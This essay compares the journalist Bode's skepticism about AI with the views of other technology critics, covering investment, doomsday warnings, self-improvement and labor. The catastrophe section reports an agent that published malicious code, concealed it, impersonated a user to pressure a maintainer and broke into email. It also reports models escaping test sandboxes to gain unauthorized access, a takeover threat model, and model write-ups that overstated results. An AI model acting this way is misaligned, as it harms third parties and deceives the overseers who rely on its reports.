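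Whether AI works is a separate question from whether investing in it pays off. A company whose model proves theorems can still lose money if rivals sell something nearly as good for less, or if its next model costs more to train than the current one earns. A company can also profit from a poor product when its customers have no alternative, which is roughly Bode's view of American broadband.

Investors have been more optimistic than Bode, though not consistently. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November 2026, in what the Associated Press called *the biggest IPO ever*, and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by December 4 they were about 45 percent above it. The offering's success can't refute Bode's belief that executives exaggerate to sell shares, because if he is right, the exaggeration would help the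 sale succeed.

Other AI shares fell in the autumn. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent on November 5, and 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip stocks fell by a quarter over October and November. This could be the start of the collapse that Bode expects or a correction after a long rise, and falling prices alone don't show which.

The Bank of England offers better support for the point about debt. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits. In May, Bode had described investment in graphics cards and data centers as an ouroboros, a snake that eats its own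 tail. The Bank warned of a risk but did not predict a crash.

The claim "may never be profitable" is also hard to refute because it has no deadline. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode says AI companies promise far more revenue than they earn, but he gives no figures. A checkable claim would name a company and a date by which its sales must cover the cost of running its models, training new ones and repaying its debts.

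### Warnings of catastrophe

Bode thinks that companies preparing to sell shares also make their software sound powerful by warning that it might kill everyone. *Selling You The End Of The World* traces some of these warnings to engineers who have frightened themselves with their own software, and others to executives who want to advertise it and help write the laws that govern it.

The largest wave of warnings began on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. His posts on X drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) recounts that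 days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. Reporters will be able to check by September 2027 whether that happened, but Bode says they never do this kind of follow-up.

Bode answered in two newsletter posts. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), from September 24, says that doomsday talk serves to make software seem more capable than it is, prepare the way for laws that protect the big companies, distance executives from their bad decisions, and distract the public from other harms. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), from September 14, describes some of those harms, such as software that makes it harder for people to get health care, and regulators that no longer function. Lennard's *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), published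 the same day, makes a similar argument about data centers and weapons.

#### What Coxon warned about

Bode writes that Coxon expects software to "gain full human-level awareness" and destroy humanity. In the later post, he says Coxon's main concern is that software has already "gone sentient". Coxon claimed neither in the resignation posts, but did predict "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire power and resources. The closest Coxon came to mentioning sentience was asking whether researchers want to train a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", which doesn't require the system to be aware of anything. Hubinger was also talking about future systems and, according to Nairobi Law Monthly, called the risk from existing models "low".

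Some people have claimed that chatbots are conscious, including the biologist Richard Dawkins, who decided that Claude was conscious after it discussed a draft of his novel. Bode responded to Dawkins in May, and seems to have used the same response against people who were making a different argument.

The usual argument for catastrophe starts with training. Developers reward a model for scoring well, and the model may learn to score well in ways they didn't want. A model that pursues the wrong goal may then treat people as obstacles, and if it is much more capable than they are, they can't stop it. At lectures he hosted in Toronto in November 2026, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described the central difficulty: "being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

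The lecturer, Paul Christiano, helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes this definition, which does not mention awareness.

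Christiano's example was a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. According to Field, the agent then hid what it had done, created a fake user to pressure the code's maintainer, and broke into the maintainer's email. Bode's answer to stories like this is that software produces only a "simulacrum" of lying or cheating. He may be right, but that doesn't reduce the harm to the maintainer.

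#### "Zero evidence"

Bode says that Coxon and others offered "zero evidence" that software was about to kill everyone. Coxon's posts do contain assertions rather than data, and Gizmodo notes that Coxon acknowledged revealing no secrets. But there was some relevant evidence elsewhere. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that, during the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Bode says that the hacking software did what its makers had programmed it to do, but both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, which suggests otherwise.

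These incidents are evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of a model, but neither they nor anything else the researchers presented establishes a 10 percent chance of extinction. Christiano's own estimates are also judgments, which nobody can check the way a computer checks a proof. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In Toronto he called the chance over three years "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

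Bode and those who warn of AI catastrophe agree about more than Bode's tone suggests. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe, in which people use powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. Bode accepts that criminals could use AI agents to develop biological weapons or take down an energy grid, and considers the fear about automated hacking "broadly authentic". Bode rejects only the loss of control, mostly by denying that AI is sentient, but AI wouldn't have to be sentient for people to lose control of it.

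#### Whether the warnings are marketing

Bode stresses that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and says that Coxon spoke up after making "a small fortune". Coxon had spent a total of three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and left Anthropic two months before any equity there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he could gain if its value rose. But he is unlikely to raise it by telling over 100 million readers that OpenAI is acting irresponsibly and that a temporary ban on improving models may be necessary.

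Bode also calls the warning belated. Coxon could have spoken sooner, but other employees had already done so. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement since 2023. Bode also notes that Coxon praised Donald Trump's deal-making on Fox News. That may reflect on Coxon's political judgment, but it has no bearing on what the models did.

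Christiano's warnings are harder to explain as marketing. According to Gibbs (2026) in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September and wrote then that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because their security is too weak to prevent theft. Speaking as a private citizen, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, according to Constantin. His message also doesn't separate executives from their decisions, since he and Coxon both blame the companies.

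None of this proves that executives' warnings are sincere. Amodei published his while preparing a huge share offering, and a company can profit even from a warning that its staff believe. But a profit motive doesn't determine whether the danger exists. Sumner (2026) argues in *Five levels of AI doom for non-AI doomers* that even if AI leaders are liars, their products could still cause a worldwide disaster.

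#### Self-improvement and slowing down

Bode calls it "documentably false" that software is recursively self-improving, meaning that each AI builds a better one. An October 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, mostly supports this. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

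Coxon, however, had said that the companies were "racing straight to" self-improving AI, not that they had reached it. Bode had already granted part of the point in *Selling You The End Of The World*, where he accepts that automation software can now build other automation software and expects this to have a lasting effect on programmers.

Bode's denial that anyone is slowing down was wrong when it appeared. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Bode posted on the fifth day of that pause and may not have known about it, but both companies had announced pauses in some evaluations that summer. The denial was more accurate as a prediction. OpenAI resumed training after eleven days, while Christiano thinks fixing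 the companies' security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve.

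## How Bode's view compares with those of other technology critics

Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, where Bode publishes, thinks much more highly of AI tools than Bode does. In his June 2026 Techdirt essay *CEOs Who Think AI Replaces Their Employees Are Just Bad CEOs*, Masnick calls the tools "powerful and important" but concludes that executives who try to replace their staff with AI are making a mistake.

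Over three months, people forwarded Masnick company-wide emails from four chief executives telling employees to start using LLMs at once or look for work elsewhere. A few companies even ranked staff by their LLM usage, measured in tokens, or small chunks of text. Masnick thinks this backfires, because anyone can waste tokens and people learn to use the tools well only if they choose to.

Masnick takes his explanation for the executives' mistake from Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box and believes in AI. An executive asks an agent for a prototype or a contract and gets one. Employees then have to review the code or check the contract's terms, and the executive never sees that work. Masnick adds that a prototype also leaves out security, legal compliance and accessibility. In his Techdirt essay, he is as blunt as Bode about layoffs, arguing that most companies that cite LLMs as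 the reason hired too many people and want an excuse that Wall Street will like better.

Bode reaches that conclusion because he thinks the software is bad and its owners don't care whether it works. Masnick thinks the software is good but executives misunderstand their own companies. Better models weaken Bode's complaint about quality, but they could strengthen Masnick's argument for a while, since executives will be more easily misled by more impressive prototypes. Masnick's argument fails only when agents can also do the reviewing.

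Masnick is less convincing when he says that companies will need more people, not fewer. In reply, a commenter called Arianity described a hypothetical company with 100 employees, 25 of them reviewers. With AI it needs only 75 employees, 35 of them reviewers, so it loses 25 jobs even though review has grown as Masnick expects. The outcome depends on whether customers order more work when it becomes cheaper, which Masnick doesn't discuss.

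### Doctorow and the saved wage

Cory Doctorow, the novelist and activist who coined "enshittification", starts his criticism of AI with investors. Pluralistic's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025) is the text of a December lecture based on the manuscript of a book published in June 2026.

Investors pay more for a dollar of earnings at a company they expect to grow. By Doctorow's figures, they pay $36 at Amazon and $10 at the retailer Target. A company that already dominates its market has little room to grow, and its shares fall steeply once investors notice. Facebook lost $240 billion in value in one day in 2022 after reporting slightly slower American growth than it had expected. Executives therefore need a new source of growth for investors to believe in, and Doctorow thinks AI has replaced cryptocurrency and the metaverse in that role.

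The growth that AI companies promise comes out of wages. An employer fires a worker, keeps half the salary and pays the other half to the AI company. Doctorow says AI can't do the worker's job, but the boss only has to believe it can for the AI company to make the sale. In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced*, he says investors don't have to believe it, as long as they sell their shares before customers ask for refunds.

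Someone still has to check the output. Automation theorists use "centaur" for a person assisted by a machine, and Doctorow uses "reverse centaur" for a person who serves the machine. In Lacy's *Cory Doctorow*, an interview for the magazine Red Pepper, he distinguishes the two by choice, much as Masnick does. He says a centaur chooses the tool, while an employer recruits a reverse centaur to do whatever the machine can't.

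Doctorow's main example is radiology. A hospital could use AI for a second opinion and let each radiologist read 98 x-rays a day instead of 100, which would cost more and catch more tumors. He expects AI salesmen to propose firing nine in ten radiologists and having the rest sign off on the AI's diagnoses. When the AI misses a tumor, the radiologist who signed off takes the blame. Doctorow calls such a job an "accountability sink", a term he borrows from the writer Dan Davies.

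In a hypothetical example, ten people each earn $80,000 a year and process 20 insurance claims a day. Their employer buys an AI system and fires nine of them. It pays the AI company half of the $720,000 saved in wages and keeps $360,000 a year. The tenth worker earns the same salary but is now responsible for 200 claims a day, with 2.4 minutes for each instead of 24. If the worker misses an error in 1 percent of the 50,000 claims processed over 250 working days, the losses from those 500 errors exceed the employer's gain only if each costs it more than $720 on average. If customers bear most of the cost, the employer can come out ahead even when the errors do more harm than the system saves.

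Doctorow expects people to miss errors because they can't stay alert for things that rarely happen. This is why airport screeners reliably find water bottles but miss the guns that government testers carry through. In programming, the senior staff most likely to catch a subtle bug are also the most expensive, so employers would save the most by firing them.

The even split is a figure of speech, not an estimate. If several companies sell similar models, competition could push the price far below half a salary. The workers would lose their jobs, the employer would keep most of the savings, and the investors would still be disappointed. So the AI bubble could burst even if Doctorow is wrong about what AI can do.

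Bode accuses media owners both of believing in the software and of not caring whether it works. Doctorow's account helps with this problem because the investors can be indifferent while the employers believe. It also covers the people who keep their jobs, whom Bode discusses less. The Politico reporters whose articles Report Builder cited were in a similar position to Doctorow's radiologist, though they had not signed off on anything.

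Like Bode, Doctorow is weak at judging what AI can do. He calls an LLM a "word-guessing program", which poorly describes software that now proves theorems. Miessler, in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, praises the reverse-centaur analogy but says Doctorow is wrong about AI's abilities, and that people who believe him will fail to prepare. The analogy can survive that objection. One of Doctorow's reverse centaurs is an Amazon driver who loses points when AI cameras catch them looking in the wrong direction, which the cameras can do without being good at driving.

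Doctorow wants the bubble to burst soon, before it grows. He opposes a new copyright over AI training because large media companies would make artists sign it away. He would rather restore sectoral bargaining, in which all the workers in an industry negotiate with all its employers. Hollywood's writers can bargain this way, but the Taft-Hartley Act of the 1940s took that right away from most American workers. He told Salon that using AI is not immoral in itself and that he sees no need for a moratorium.

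### What managers do with AI

Brian Merchant, a journalist and historian of the Luddites, thinks the argument should be about what management can do with the software, not how powerful it is. On a July podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, Bateman and Merchant's *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), he says this has been the question about machines for 200 years. The English stocking makers of the early 1800s faced a fairly crude machine, the wide frame. Workers used it to make pieces of cloth, which they stitched into stockings that came apart at the seam. But less skilled people could make them quickly, and factory owners ignored laws that required a seven-year apprenticeship.

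Merchant sees the same thing happening to translators, whose employers give them machine output to correct and then pay them less because correcting takes less skill. Managers can also use AI to threaten anyone who asks for a raise or tries to organize a union, and the threat works even if the managers don't believe it themselves. Merchant relies on accounts from hundreds of workers and admits they are "a little bit self selecting".

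Merchant's approach avoids much of Bode's trouble with proving what an owner secretly wanted, but how well the technology works still matters. Jon Bateman, the host, pointed out that if AI is mostly an excuse and the software then fails, the trend should end fairly quickly. Bateman also asked about customers, since human interpreters are expensive and hard to schedule. Merchant welcomes AI where it creates a new market, such as translating menus for tourists who would never have hired an interpreter, and expects conflict where it enters an existing one. His only general answer to those conflicts is to give workers a say, and his best current example is the union contract at Politico.

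Merchant's more recent posts have moved further from the jobs forecasts. Merchant (2026), in *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, writes that AI is mostly making workers miserable instead of replacing tens of millions of them. A day earlier, Merchant (2026), in *Why office workers are turning against AI*, discussed an analysis of employee reviews on Glassdoor. People in leadership roles described AI most favorably, while insurance claims adjusters were strikingly hostile. Merchant attributes the difference to power. But software engineers also leaned positive, and most of them are not bosses. They may have more control over how they use the tools, or the tools may just be better at code.

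Other critics on the labor side disagree about whether workers are losing jobs to AI. *Working 9 to Hype*, the August 2026 episode of Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, attributes layoffs blamed on "AI innovation" to job discrimination and the spread of gig work. Garrison Lovely, in Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026), traces employers' use of computers to discipline workers back to the first machines, but accepts that young white-collar workers are already losing jobs to AI. Bode could also hold Lovely's position, since a critic can distrust employers and still think the software works.

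### Critics who tested the software

Molly White, who became known for criticizing cryptocurrency, tried AI tools before judging them. She reports in *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* that an LLM caught real mistakes in her newsletter, though it also raised some false alarms, and wrote a short script that worked unchanged. When she was working on a browser extension, a coding assistant suggested so much plausible but broken code that she turned it off. She compared the tools to a sloppy intern and decided that their usefulness didn't justify the energy they consume or the treatment of the underpaid workers who label their training data.

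Some of what White wrote in 2024 is now out of date. She called an advertisement in which someone asks an AI to write a 3D game "pure fantasy", but gamers now post playable demos built with LLMs. Her comparison of AI's benefits with its drawbacks needs new figures for both, since AI has become more capable and the data centers have grown. Her advice to other critics holds up better. She warned that when they dismiss AI outright, they lose the trust of readers who have found it useful. Bode grants that some AI is useful but seldom says which.

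The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor can explain failed forecasts without accusing anyone of lying. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates progress in AI models from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products across the economy. Adoption is slow because organizations have to change. Factories needed decades to get much benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign them around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that we can learn much about jobs from test scores, because a lawyer's daily work is different from answering bar exam questions.

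The essay came out before the mathematical proofs of 2026, but its argument about adoption would fail only if employers also reorganized whole occupations within a few years. The argument would be useful to Bode because asking what a company must change before it can use a model is a good way for a reporter to challenge an executive's forecast, even when the model works.

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a "normal" technology, so they expect AI to have large effects eventually. Doctorow uses "normal" for something much smaller, a "plugin" like a new feature in a word processor. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend more of their working time supervising AI, which sounds like Doctorow's reverse centaur without the exploitation. They would rather make society more resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict who may build powerful models.

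### Fear as a sales pitch

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, is closest to Bode on executives' warnings about AI. In *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* (2026), she argues that technology leaders advertise their systems by talking up the dangers, and calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Sam Altman spoke of a risk to human existence in 2023, but by April 2026, Olson writes, he and his peers had turned to warning about job losses.

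Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have since softened their warnings about job losses. Newport reports in *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs* that Altman told a conference in Australia he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse, and that Amodei now says AI will replace large parts of jobs rather than whole ones. If the warnings were such effective marketing, it is odd to drop them. Perhaps the public backlash made them do more harm than good. But a theory that counts both the warnings and their withdrawal as marketing would fit anything an executive says, so neither is good evidence for it.

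| Critic | Is the technology useful? | Why do employers adopt it? | What should be done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bode | Sometimes, but companies oversell it | To cut costs and weaken labor | Antitrust enforcement, limits on media ownership, public media |
| Masnick | Very, for people who choose it | Executives don't see the work a prototype leaves out | Executives should learn its limits |
| Doctorow | Yes, as an ordinary tool | Sellers promise a share of the saved wages | Burst the bubble, restore sectoral bargaining |
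| Merchant | For some tasks, such as code | It gives managers leverage over workers | Union contracts, worker control |
| White | For small tasks, as of 2024 | To raise profits, even if quality falls | Weigh the costs, resist the hype |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes, but adoption is slow | It pays once they have reorganized the work | Build resilience |

### Telecom, the press and the problem of motive

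Bode's telecom history fits Doctorow's theory of growth well, since the cable companies turned to mergers once they ran out of new subscribers. That history is a good reason to distrust corporate promises, but it applies imperfectly to AI, because keeping the jobs promised in a merger is up to the company, while an AI company can't decide whether its next model will work.

Other critics also complain about press coverage of AI. In the AI Now Institute's *How AI Adoption Is Sitting With Workers*, Merchant warns of a "wide gulf" between chief executives' predictions and what happens at work. White says the media reprint AI companies' stories uncritically. Bode differs in making the press a main subject and giving reporters rules they could follow immediately.

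Bode also puts more weight on corruption, and complained in September that stories about AI doom hardly mentioned it or deregulation, writing that the real problem with AI is the people who use it. This makes Bode's remedies harder to achieve, because antitrust enforcement needs working regulators and Bode says there aren't any. A union can negotiate over AI at one workplace without waiting for regulators, although sectoral bargaining would need a new law.

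If corrupt people are the problem, it is natural to judge a claim by who makes it. Bode dismisses the researchers who warn of extinction as overpaid young men who lack the experience and credentials to judge. Motives and credentials do affect how far to trust someone's word, but a claim that someone would make whether or not it was true is not evidence either way. Bode often writes as if such a claim should make readers more doubtful. If a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a product can do a certain job, and its maker would say it can regardless, the reader's estimate should stay at 30 percent after the announcement.

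Bateman put a similar objection to Merchant, who called the AI industry's warnings about Chinese competition more than 90 percent specious. Bateman agreed that the companies had selfish reasons for raising the subject, but said voters still had to decide whether the danger was real. Merchant replied that the United States was already using AI badly in war, which at least addressed how AI is used rather than the companies' motives. The same objection could be made to Doctorow's claim that AI bosses love safety advocates because a dangerous product sounds valuable. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a review by a longtime fan, challenges his cynicism about safety advocates.

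Critics have interests too, though that doesn't make their criticism false. Bode's newsletter asks readers for paid subscriptions, and an audience that dislikes AI companies presumably enjoys reading that the companies are lying.

Motive is more useful for deciding which claims to check first, and Bode sometimes uses it that way. Fear of automated hacking could sell software as well as fear of extinction could, but Bode accepts that the fear of hacking is mostly genuine because the attacks have become faster and larger.
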